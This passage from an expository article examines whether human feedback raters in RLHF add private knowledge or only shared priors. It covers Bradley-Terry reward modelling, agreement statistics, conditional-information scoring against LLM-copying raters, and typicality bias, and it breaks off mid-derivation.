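# Whether human feedback raters supply private knowledge or recycle shared priors

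## What raters do and what their judgments could contain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. It starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers pay raters to compare the model's answers, then train it further towards the kind the raters preferred. A rater may prefer an answer because they know something relevant from their education, work or experience of the problem, or just because it looks the way good answers usually do. The data record which answer the rater chose, but not which of these reasons led to the choice.

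### From a stranger's prompt to a trained model

Much later work follows the pipeline that OpenAI used for InstructGPT and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and about 40 contractors judged the outputs. OpenAI asked them to infer, as best they could, what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The job therefore involved some guessing, and the paper concedes that a rater's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended.

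After OpenAI first trained the language model on answers that raters wrote, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, to give the preferred response the higher number. The comparisons from one ranking are not independent pieces of evidence, and when the researchers shuffled them into the data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. That stage used no human labels, so the raters' rankings influenced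 the final model only through the reward model's scores.

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes five-point scales that allow a tie and eight-point scales that don't, and notes that developers often reduce the finer scale to "A or B" before training. The chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with more than 6,400 raters, the developers collected three to five judgments per item, each with a reason of a sentence or two, and encouraged raters to search the internet. They dropped items on which even the three closest judgments lay far apart, on the view that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. If only one rater noticed what the others missed, dropping the item discards that rater's knowledge.

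In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse tracking to follow what raters read before choosing between two responses. Raters re-read a response in roughly half of the trials, most often the one they went on to choose, and rarely went back to the prompt. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between raters, and long reading times with lower agreement. These findings suggest that many choices rest more on comparing the two responses with each other than on checking either against the prompt, but they are only weak evidence about what the raters knew.

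### What the Bradley-Terry formula assumes

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

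*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the usual derivation. Each rater has a hidden utility for each response. Each time the rater compares two responses, random noise from a bell-like distribution (the Gumbel) shifts both utilities, and the rater picks the response whose utility is then higher. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula above. The derivation allows each rater their own utilities, but the training step fits a single reward function to everyone's pooled choices. In effect, it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random variation around a common score.

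Real choices depart from this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison. It also cites a proof that one cannot identify the mixture in a mixed group of raters from pairwise choices; that requires rankings of three or more responses.

The formula also has no term for why a rater chose a response, which matters more here. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the reward stands for whatever aspects of the response the rater was using. A choice based on spotting a dangerous dose therefore counts as much in training as one based on tidy bullet points. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain that the method depends on each rater having a preference, the task capturing it, and pooling recovering the signal when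 raters disagree. They think this is a reasonable approximation when raters understand the criteria in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views, as with pairs where one response is plainly better.

### Four components of a label

Suppose a user writes that a weekly alendronate tablet, a common osteoporosis drug, upsets their stomach, and asks how to take it. Response A is long, kind and well laid out. It recommends taking the tablet with breakfast and lying down if queasy. Response B, in three flat sentences, recommends taking it after getting up, with plain water and nothing else, staying upright and eating nothing for at least half an hour, and seeing the doctor if the discomfort continues. B is right because food stops the body absorbing the drug, and lying down lets the tablet irritate the gullet.

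A nurse picks B because they have told patients this many times. That knowledge is a private signal, which is information that a rater gets from careful judgment or first-hand knowledge and that others cannot assume. It doesn't have to come from a profession, since a crowdworker who read the drug's leaflet would have it too.

Our crowdworker does not read the leaflet and picks A. Pills that upset the stomach go with food, and longer, tidier answers usually come from someone who took trouble. Most raters hold these expectations before they look at the item, and together they make up the shared prior. Length and layout are cheap signals, cues on which raters can agree without careful judgment. (The shared prior can also favour familiar wording as such, a tendency known as typicality bias.)

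The patient, who has taken the drug for years, is harder to classify. The patient remembers the burning from once lying down after taking the tablet, which is a private signal in favour of B. But the patient also takes the tablet with coffee every week and has noticed no harm, because nobody can feel a drug failing to absorb, so on coffee the patient has only the same guess as the crowdworker. The patient also finds B curt and would prefer a kinder answer, which is personal taste. Because these considerations are so evenly balanced, the patient might choose A on Monday and B on Thursday, and that variation is noise.

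Noise has several sources. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ambiguity and fatigue among the influences on real labels, along with instructions, expertise and values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes a rater's stable perspective from changes in the rater's state during the work, which most research on rater differences has not addressed. Raters with no view still have to choose an answer, and these non-attitudes are also noise.

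As bookkeeping, one can write rater i's leaning towards A as

leaning = m + kᵢ + tᵢ + eᵢ

where m is the shared prior, k the private signal, t taste and e noise. Hiring more raters averages out e. It does nothing to m, which is the same for all of them. If each crowdworker independently picks the wrong response with probability 0.7, a majority of three picks it 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. Extra raters make the error look more certain.

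### Knowledge and taste

The nurse and the crowdworker disagree about a fact, and one of them is wrong. The patient who wants kindness and a nurse who does not care about tone differ in what they value, and neither is mistaken. A rough test for telling these cases apart is whether the raters would still disagree if they had all the relevant information. The crowdworker would switch to B after reading the leaflet, but the patient would still find B curt.

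People can agree on every fact about two responses and still choose differently. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone asking how to get to a campus. One response names two travel options and mentions cost. The other recommends a single option in a dozen words or fewer. Of the four criteria, the first response meets only those for options and cost, and the second meets only those for brevity and decisiveness. A rater who puts 70% of the weight on options and cost scores the responses 0.70 to 0.30, while a rater who puts 70% on brevity and decisiveness scores them 0.30 to 0.70.

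In practice, the two kinds of disagreement are hard to separate. A nurse's apparent taste for short answers may come from having watched worried patients stop reading after the first paragraph.

Which kind a developer wants depends on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. The nurse is simply a better rater than the crowdworker only when raters give evidence about facts. When they give evidence about community views, the crowdworker's typical reaction is part of what the developer wants to measure, and a panel of nurses would distort the result. Coyne reads the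 InstructGPT instructions as leaving the rater's role open, because a rater told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view.

### Why a correct guess can add little

The shared prior is still useful, because it summarizes experience and is often correct. Many drugs that upset the stomach do so less when taken with food, and careful answers are often longer than careless ones. A rater who relied only on this prior would judge a good share of items correctly.

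A base model has already largely learned the expectations that most people share, because it learns from an enormous body of human writing, which repeats those expectations most often. Direct evidence for this is thin. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites research in which base models, given enough attempts at each problem, matched or beat versions with further training. That research concerns skill at tasks, so it applies to raters' expectations only by analogy. Coyne mentions more relevant early studies, in which training on a language model's rankings worked about as well as training on people's.

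However, a base model can represent the polite, complete answer and still produce something else. Labels that repeat the common view can teach it which of its possible continuations people want, which makes them worth paying for early in training. They become less valuable as they accumulate, because each new one confirms what the model would by then have predicted. The nurse's label on the alendronate question, by contrast, correctly contradicts the obvious guess.

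### Agreement beyond chance

Developers usually check raters by comparing them with one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that its screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that took no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Selecting raters for skill may therefore not increase agreement. Raw percentages are hard to interpret because two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time.

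Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If two raters judge the same 100 answers, and both accept 70, both reject 10, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects, their observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater accepts 80 answers, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction can be large when nearly every item gets the same verdict. If each rater accepts 99 answers out of 100 and the two reject different ones, they agree on 98, but chance agreement is 0.9802 and kappa is about −0.01.

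Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can weight large differences on a scale more heavily than small ones.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. In its simplest form, it is the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. When the correlation is near 1, two raters score the same answer almost identically.

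All three statistics correct for chance agreement, but not for agreement based on a superficial signal such as length. Suppose two raters always choose the longer response, which appears on the left half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, but they agree on every pair, so kappa is 1 even though neither has read the responses. Conditional information accounts for the shared signal by measuring how much one rater's label helps predict the other's once the signal is known.

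### The MultiPref dataset

MultiPref, a public dataset, contains 10,461 comparisons drawn from 5,323 prompts. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), two crowdworkers and two expert raters judged each comparison, for 41,844 labels in all. Each label records an overall choice or a tie, whether the preference was clear or slight, separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the time taken. *ResponseRank* reports 227 raters, while *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 189.

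Agreement between raters is low. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.268, with disagreements weighted by the square of their distance on the scale. In a sample of disputed pairs they read, they traced 38% of the disputes at least partly to length and 14% to errors in a response. Taste seems to account for more of the disagreement than knowledge does, though the researchers could easily have missed errors that only a specialist would notice.

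Pan and colleagues examined at what stage of the judgment raters begin to disagree. They took comparisons in which one response scored at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. A rater's overall choice contradicted this ordering 0.6% of the time when the ordering came from the rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it came from the average of the other raters' scores on the same 2,707 comparisons. Using a single other rater's scores instead of the average produced a similar increase. So raters already disagree about how helpful or truthful a response is, before they weigh one quality against another. The 0.6% may somewhat understate how often raters' choices conflict with their views on the criteria, since a rater who has already picked a winner can fill in the scores to match.

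MultiPref defines an expert as someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field. By that definition, a patient and a nurse with a bachelor's degree and twenty years on a ward would both count as ordinary crowdworkers.

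## How to measure what a rating adds beyond a shared guess

Even if MultiPref's raters agreed more often, that would not show that they knew more, since raters can agree by following a cheap signal.

### Two pools that agree equally often

In a thought experiment, two pools of raters choose between responses labelled A and B. In every pair, one response, Z, looks more familiar. One response is also better, but familiarity doesn't predict which, so Z is better in half of the pairs. A and B are each the familiar response in half of the pairs and the better response in half.

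In pool 1, each rater picks Z with probability 0.9, whatever its quality. In pool 2, each rater picks the better response with probability 0.9, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters from pool 1 agree when both pick Z or both reject it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Two raters from pool 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which also happens with probability 0.82. Chance agreement is 0.5 in both pools, so kappa is 0.64 in both, even though raters in pool 1 pick the better response 50% of the time and those in pool 2 pick it 90% of the time.

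Anyone with an answer key could tell the pools apart by their raters' errors. Raters in pool 1 tend to err on the same pairs, those where the familiar response is worse, and the correlation between two raters' errors is 0.64, compared with zero in pool 2. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts n raters with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent raters. Ten raters from pool 1 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

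Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did this calculation for ten language models acting as judges. They found an average error correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine such judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Measuring error correlation this way requires known correct answers, which preference data seldom include.

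### Conditional information

Without a key, one can still calculate the conditional information between two raters' labels, provided someone has recorded Z. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, measure this as

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_{a,b} | P(Xᵢ = a, Xⱼ = b | z) − P(Xᵢ = a | z) P(Xⱼ = b | z) |

Here Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the two raters' labels. The first term inside the bars is how often a combination of labels occurs when Z has the value z. The second is how often it would occur if the labels were independent given Z. The formula sums the absolute differences between these terms and averages over the values of Z. The result is the total-variation form of conditional information, which is zero only if the labels are independent given Z.

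In pool 2, A is the better response in half of the pairs in which Z is A. The probability that both raters pick A is 0.81 when A is better and 0.01 when it is worse, so on average they both pick it 41% of the time. The pairs in which Z is B give the same result with the letters exchanged.

| Labels of the two raters | Pool 1, actual | Pool 1, if unrelated | Pool 2, actual | Pool 2, if unrelated |
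|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| B and A | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| B and B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Every gap in pool 1 is zero, so the conditional information is 0. In pool 2 every gap is 0.16, so the four add up to 0.64. Without conditioning on Z, pool 1 would also score 0.64, because over all pairs its labels split evenly between A and B and match 82% of the time.

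Some papers report half this figure. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) takes the best rule for telling paired reports from unrelated ones, and defines the unconditioned measure as the rate at which that rule correctly flags paired reports minus the rate at which it wrongly flags unrelated ones. In pool 2, the best rule flags two reports as paired when their labels match. Labels match in 82% of paired reports and 50% of unrelated ones, so the measure is 0.32.

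The reason for removing easily read signals, such as length and polish, predates language models. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that early work on peer prediction, which scores raters against one another without a known answer, usually assumed that each rater had a single private signal and no other information about the item. Real raters can also see length and polish. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) worked through an example in which students grade essays. A grader reads an essay's length without error, its writing with 90% accuracy and its quality with only 70% accuracy, and well-written essays are usually good ones. By Shannon's measure, a grader who checks all three shares 0.9305 units of information with a peer who did the same, while a grader who skips quality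 shares 0.9190. Once the calculation conditions on the peer's readings of length and writing, the careful grader shares 0.0115 units with the peer's reading of quality and the other grader shares 0.0041. The careful grader now shares 2.8 times as much as the other, up from about 1% more, though both amounts are very small.

One can also measure what the next vote adds by conditioning on the votes already collected. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) prove that an ideal forecaster's expected gain from one more vote equals the conditional information in that vote. They measured the gain for fitted forecasters on three collections of dialogue that raters had labelled for emotion. In one, the first vote raised the forecast probability of another rater's actual label by an average factor of about 1.8, and the second raised it by a further factor of 1.25. The second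 vote also added less than the first in the other two collections. These gains include whatever the raters' shared prior contributes, because the forecasts did not condition on an easily obtained signal.

### Scoring one rater at a time

Conditional information describes a pool of raters as a whole. To score a single rater, Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapted an existing rule called correlated agreement, which some payment schemes are also based on. Their conditioned version uses a language model's answers as Z and works as follows.

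1. The requester, meaning whoever commissioned the labels, has a language model answer the questions and groups them by its answer.
2. Within each group, the requester works out which labels count as agreeing. Two labels agree if raters give them to the same question more often than they would if their labels were unrelated. With two options this usually just means identical labels.
3. For each question the rater answered, the requester picks a random peer who also answered it. If their labels agree, the rater gains a point.
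4. The requester then picks a question from the same group that the peer answered, and compares the peer's label there with the rater's label on the original question. If these agree, the rater loses a point.
5. The rater's score is the average over their questions, with each group weighted by its share of the whole dataset.

Suppose the model chooses A, the long and friendly answer, on the alendronate question. Two nurses both choose B, so the first nurse gains a point. On another question, the model and the second nurse both choose A. That A does not match the first nurse's B on the alendronate question, so the first nurse loses nothing. Two crowdworkers who choose A whenever the model does would gain a point on the alendronate question but lose it when their answers are compared across the two questions.

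In pool 1 the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.82, so the score is zero. In pool 2 they are 0.82 and 0.50, which leaves 0.32. A rater in pool 2 who copied Z on half of their questions would score 0.16. (The paper equates the expected score with the full sum of 0.64, but scoring agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0 counts only the positive gaps, which are half of it. The ranking of raters is the same either way.)

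How well the score protects against cheating depends on how well Z captures the answers that raters might copy. If Z accounted for everything that copied answers have in common with one another and with the truth, no form of cheating could gain a rater more than a small amount. A weaker condition is enough against raters who, on each question, either answer carefully or else copy or guess. The condition is that, given Z, two careful labels share more information than a copied label shares with either a careful label or another copied one. It does not cover raters who work out their own answer and then blend it with the model's.

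### What the experiments found

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested these conditions on MultiPref and on 3,459 social media comments posted under political news in August 2021. Five crowdworkers had judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic. The researchers collected three independent sets of answers from each of five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi. One set served as Z, and the others simulated raters who had copied a model.

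Before conditioning, GPT-4's preference labels shared more information with a human's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. After conditioning on a separate set of GPT-4 answers, the two experts' labels shared more. The same held on every dataset when the conditioning answers came from the model that produced the copied labels. When they came from a different model, copied labels often kept much of their correlation with human ones. The requester therefore needs answers from the model that was copied, or from one that answers very much like it.

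On MultiPref, two humans' labels still shared about 0.28 given Gemma, Mistral or Phi, 0.27 given GPT-3.5, and 0.23 given GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.64 in the two-option example because the MultiPref labels have five levels. Two sets of GPT-4 answers shared 0.26 given a third set, the only case in which two sets of a model's answers shared more than two humans' labels did. GPT-3.5 came close on toxicity, with 0.161 compared with 0.167 for the humans.

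The stronger condition failed, even when all the answers came from one model. Conditioning on one set of answers did not make the other sets independent of one another or of the human labels. The remaining dependence was sometimes tiny on hatefulness, where several pairs of different models fell below 0.01, but on MultiPref no pair fell below 0.05, which is roughly the level random labels produce.

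A single answer is a noisy measure of what a model tends to output, and noise in Z can make a pool look better informed than it is. If the requester's record of which response looks familiar is wrong in 10% of pairs, the conditional information in pool 1 rises from 0 to 0.23, even though its raters still know nothing about quality. A positive figure for human raters is therefore weak evidence of careful judgment unless Z captures the low-effort signal well.

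### Finding simulated cheaters

No dataset records which raters cheated, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues added simulated cheaters. They replaced up to 20% of the raters with copies of a model's answers, others with random answerers, and others with raters who gave the most common label 90% of the time. They measured how well the scores separated original raters from cheaters by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

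With GPT-4 as the copied model, the conditioned score reached an AUC of 0.85 on MultiPref, against 0.70 for ordinary correlated agreement. The gap was wider in unfavourable crowds. At the tenth percentile of trials, the AUC was 0.77 for the conditioned score and 0.43 for the ordinary one, which means the ordinary score tended to rank cheaters above the original raters in the worst tenth of trials. On the three kinds of comment label, the conditioned score led by only 0.01 or 0.02.

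The advantage on MultiPref also depended on which model was copied. The table adds a much older method, which estimates each rater's error rates and the correct answers together, without using Z.

| Model the cheaters copied (MultiPref) | Ordinary correlated agreement | Estimated error rates | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
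| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Phi | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The older method does at least as well when the copied model's answers differ from human ones, because the cheaters stand out. It does badly with GPT-4, whose copied answers resemble those of good raters. The second case is the one that matters now, because models are stronger and copying is common. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 60% of researchers with over five years of crowdsourcing experience reported seeing such copying.

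With the model's answers to only half the questions, the score still beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of dataset and model. A requester who doesn't know which model the cheaters use can calculate the score for several models and keep each rater's lowest.

These tests treat every original rater as careful, but some may have cheated, and some scored below the average cheater. The planted cheaters were also cruder than a real rater who skims both responses and goes with a first impression. The experiments only distinguished people from copied answers, which is easier than distinguishing a nurse from a crowdworker.

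All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no one seems to have repeated the conditioned test with current ones. Llama and Gemini models refused to answer the toxicity questions at the time, but refusals are no longer much of an obstacle. *Rating the Raters* (2026) had newer models rate 5,990 comments for hate speech. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused none, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 0.7%. Scores based on the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with scores based on human ratings. So conditioning on a current model's ratings would probably leave less shared information between two humans than conditioning on GPT-4's did, at least on this task.

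One result also hints that ratings would still add something after the shared guess is removed. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge tracked the average human rating about as well as a committee of two people. Adding people to the committee improved the match substantially, while averaging repeated GPT-5 judgments improved it only slightly. The extra people may have contributed careful judgment, or they may have brought the average closer to a leaning the whole group shared.

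### Knowledge that only one rater has

If the nurse is in a pool of crowdworkers who all follow Z, the nurse's expected score is zero, the same as theirs, because their labels, given Z, have no relation to what the nurse knows. If one peer in ten were another nurse with the same knowledge, and all the nurses read the questions as accurately as the raters in pool 2, the first nurse's expected score would be 0.032.

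Because peer prediction uses peers as the standard, it needs a statistical link between a rater's private signal and the peer's report (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026). Without that link, a rater does at least as well by giving the same answer every time as by being honest. Kong and Schoenebeck build this requirement into their scheme, which works only if at least two raters find it worthwhile to gather the most demanding kind of information. MultiPref has two experts per comparison, but a degree in the same field doesn't guarantee that both know the fact needed to judge a particular answer.

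Comparing judgments with real outcomes can reveal knowledge that no peer shares. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score used nine facts about the patient. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine facts, then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had used nothing beyond those facts, a swap should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps reduced accuracy and 2 improved it. The doctors therefore knew something that the nine facts left out, perhaps from talking to the patients.

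Even so, they were less accurate overall than a simple rule, so a rater can be worse than a model and still add information to it. Their decisions were correct for 55% of patients, whereas admitting everyone with a risk score above 1 was correct for 60% and caught nearly as many of the patients who needed care.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) expresses this as the increase in the best achievable payoff when human decisions are added to a model's predictions. If the payoff is the chance of choosing the better response, Z alone gives 0.5 in the two-pool example. Adding a rater from pool 2 raises the payoff to 0.9, while adding one from pool 1 leaves it at 0.5. Both methods need a record of what turned out to be right. A drug reference could supply that for the alendronate question, but no comparable source exists for judging whether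 an answer is too curt.

### Knowledge that the model shares

In the two-pool example, Z carries no information about quality. A good model's answer carries a lot, so conditioning on it removes true knowledge along with shared guesses. Suppose Z is a model's choice and the raters in pool 2 are still right 90% of the time. If the model is right in 80% of pairs, the conditional information between two raters falls from 0.64 to 0.41. It falls to 0.12 if the model is right in 95% of pairs, and to 0.03 at 99%.

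A low figure can therefore mean that the raters are guessing or that the model's answers already reflect what they know. The difference may not matter to a developer deciding whether to buy more labels, since the labels add little either way. It should matter when deciding whether to keep a rater, because a competent nurse and a careless one would get almost the same score on questions the model answers well. Zhang, Pang and colleagues note that if models become much better than people at a task, whatever human labels still have in common may be shared mistakes, which the score would reward. In the extreme case where Z is always right, the score would reward only shared mistakes.

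### Biases that the model lacks

If the raters in pool 1 were choosing the longer response and the requester conditioned on a model that ignores length, then given the model's answer, their labels would still match 82% of the time and their conditional information would be 0.64, the same as pool 2's.

Something like this could have happened with MultiPref. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prompted the models not to let length influence their evaluation, but length plays a part in many of the human raters' disagreements. If two humans both liked long answers, that shared preference could remain after the conditioning and count as human information. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), model judges scored longer responses lower than people did, and people gave more credit to creative and engaging ones. The developer may want to learn a shared taste for creative answers, but the score cannot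 distinguish that taste from a bias.

The requester can add length to Z, but this requires more data. With five-point labels, each value of Z needs its own table of 25 label combinations. The model's five possible answers bring the total to 125, and splitting the questions into long and short doubles it to 250. Biases that nobody has thought to record remain in the score. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with the help of model judges, instead considers two explanations of any agreement, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive.

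## How familiarity and presentation sway judgments

Someone has to identify a bias before a requester can remove it from a score. The best-studied biases in ratings are preferring familiar text and trusting answers more readily when they are confident, long or neatly laid out. Both are part of the shared prior because they can push every rater the same way.

### Why familiar text seems better and truer

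In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like something more after encountering it several times, although the liking can fade with too much exposure. In the illusory truth effect, people are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before. Participants in these experiments typically read a list of trivia statements and later rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies that report inflated effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, which they describe as a small effect.

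The usual explanation for both effects is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. According to *When twice is better than once*, things that are easy to process feel familiar, and familiar things feel pleasant. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people notice the ease more readily than its cause. Ease is often a reasonable cue, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, but it misleads when it comes from something irrelevant, such as repetition or rhyme. For example, people rate "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than the unrhymed version ending in "unmasks".

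Applying these experiments to rating work requires an inference. Raters have seldom read a particular response before, only many like it, and Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, note that other ways of making statements easier to process, such as changing their visual contrast, have had mixed results. However, raters usually see two responses side by side, which may strengthen the effect. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites an experiment in which the illusory truth effect was reliable only when people judged fluent and less fluent statements together.

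Whether knowledge protects a rater depends on what the rater consults first. Schmidt and Heck compare two models of how people judge a statement. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that they go by familiarity, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The probability of accepting a false statement is then

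knowledge first: (1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)

familiarity first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose a nurse reads that a patient should take alendronate with food, which is false but resembles correct advice about many other drugs. The nurse has a 0.9 chance of knowing the correct advice (K), a 0.3 chance of relying on familiarity (F), and a 0.5 chance of guessing "true" if neither knowledge nor familiarity decides the answer (G). A nurse who searches their memory before relying on familiarity accepts the statement 6.5% of the time. If familiarity comes first, the nurse accepts it 33.5% of the time, despite having the same knowledge.

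Earlier experiments favoured the familiarity-first model. In three new experiments, Schmidt and Heck varied the share of true statements and again found signs that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false, as that model predicts. But they could not reject the knowledge-first model if people's knowledge of true statements differs from their knowledge of false ones. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the effect of repetition persisted among people who had the relevant knowledge or were paid to be accurate. An expert rater's label may therefore still partly reflect the shared prior.

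### A reward with a term for familiarity

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that the same tendency affects preference labels, and named it typicality bias. They split r(x, y), the reward that raters' choices imply for a response y to a prompt x, into three parts:

reward = r_true + α × log π_ref + ε

Here r_true is how well the response serves its purpose. π_ref, short for π_ref(y | x), is the probability that a base model gives the response, and log is the natural logarithm. Text that resembles what people have often read gets a high probability. The weight α measures how strongly raters favour such text when usefulness is equal, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Anyone with the base model can calculate log π_ref without hiring a rater, so the developer learns nothing new about the response from the part of a label that comes from this term.

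To estimate α, the researchers needed pairs of equally useful responses. They used HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took correctness as the measure of true usefulness and helpfulness as the reward, and found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They calculated each response's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under two large base models. The fitted α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

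Suppose two responses are equally correct, but the tokens of one are on average twice as probable as those of the other. The log-probabilities then differ by 0.69 per token. Multiplying by α gives a reward gap of 0.40 or 0.45, so under the Bradley-Terry formula raters would choose the more typical response 60% or 61% of the time. Real differences in quality could easily outweigh this moderate preference.

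Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets. The base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. These checks are weaker because they don't control for correctness, so a preference for accurate text could produce the same figures if accurate text is also more probable. Some of the labels also came from models rather than people. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Skywork mixes human and model labels.

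### Equal correctness is not equal quality

The HelpSteer result shows that raters find typical text more helpful when they consider it equally correct, but familiarity may not be the reason. Of two responses without errors, one can be clearer, more complete or closer to what the user asked. A base model will usually assign a higher probability to a well-organized answer than to a rambling one, so a rater's sound preference for the well-organized answer would count as bias in the fitted α.

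Length could have a similar effect. Later tokens in a text are usually easier to predict because more context precedes them, so longer responses tend to have a higher average probability per token. If raters favour longer responses, whatever their reasons, some of that preference will appear in α.

Matching the pairs on correctness scores could also lead the researchers to underestimate the bias, because those scores come from raters too. If familiar text seems truer, raters will have scored some familiar responses as more correct than they were, and the matching would remove that part of the bias. A cleaner test would give raters the same content in more and less typical wording, and have specialists confirm that nothing else had changed.

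The estimate is therefore good evidence that ratings track something a base model already represents, but weaker evidence that raters are making a mistake. The first point matters more to a developer deciding whether more labels would add information, because even a correct label adds little if the model could have predicted it.

### How a small leaning can narrow a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues use their equation to explain mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to keep giving nearly the same answer. In their example, a model was asked five times for a joke about coffee, and each time it told the one about coffee that files a police report because it got mugged.

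Their derivation starts from the reinforcement-learning stage, where a number β sets how heavily drift from the base model counts against the trained model π. A standard result gives the best possible compromise between reward and drift as

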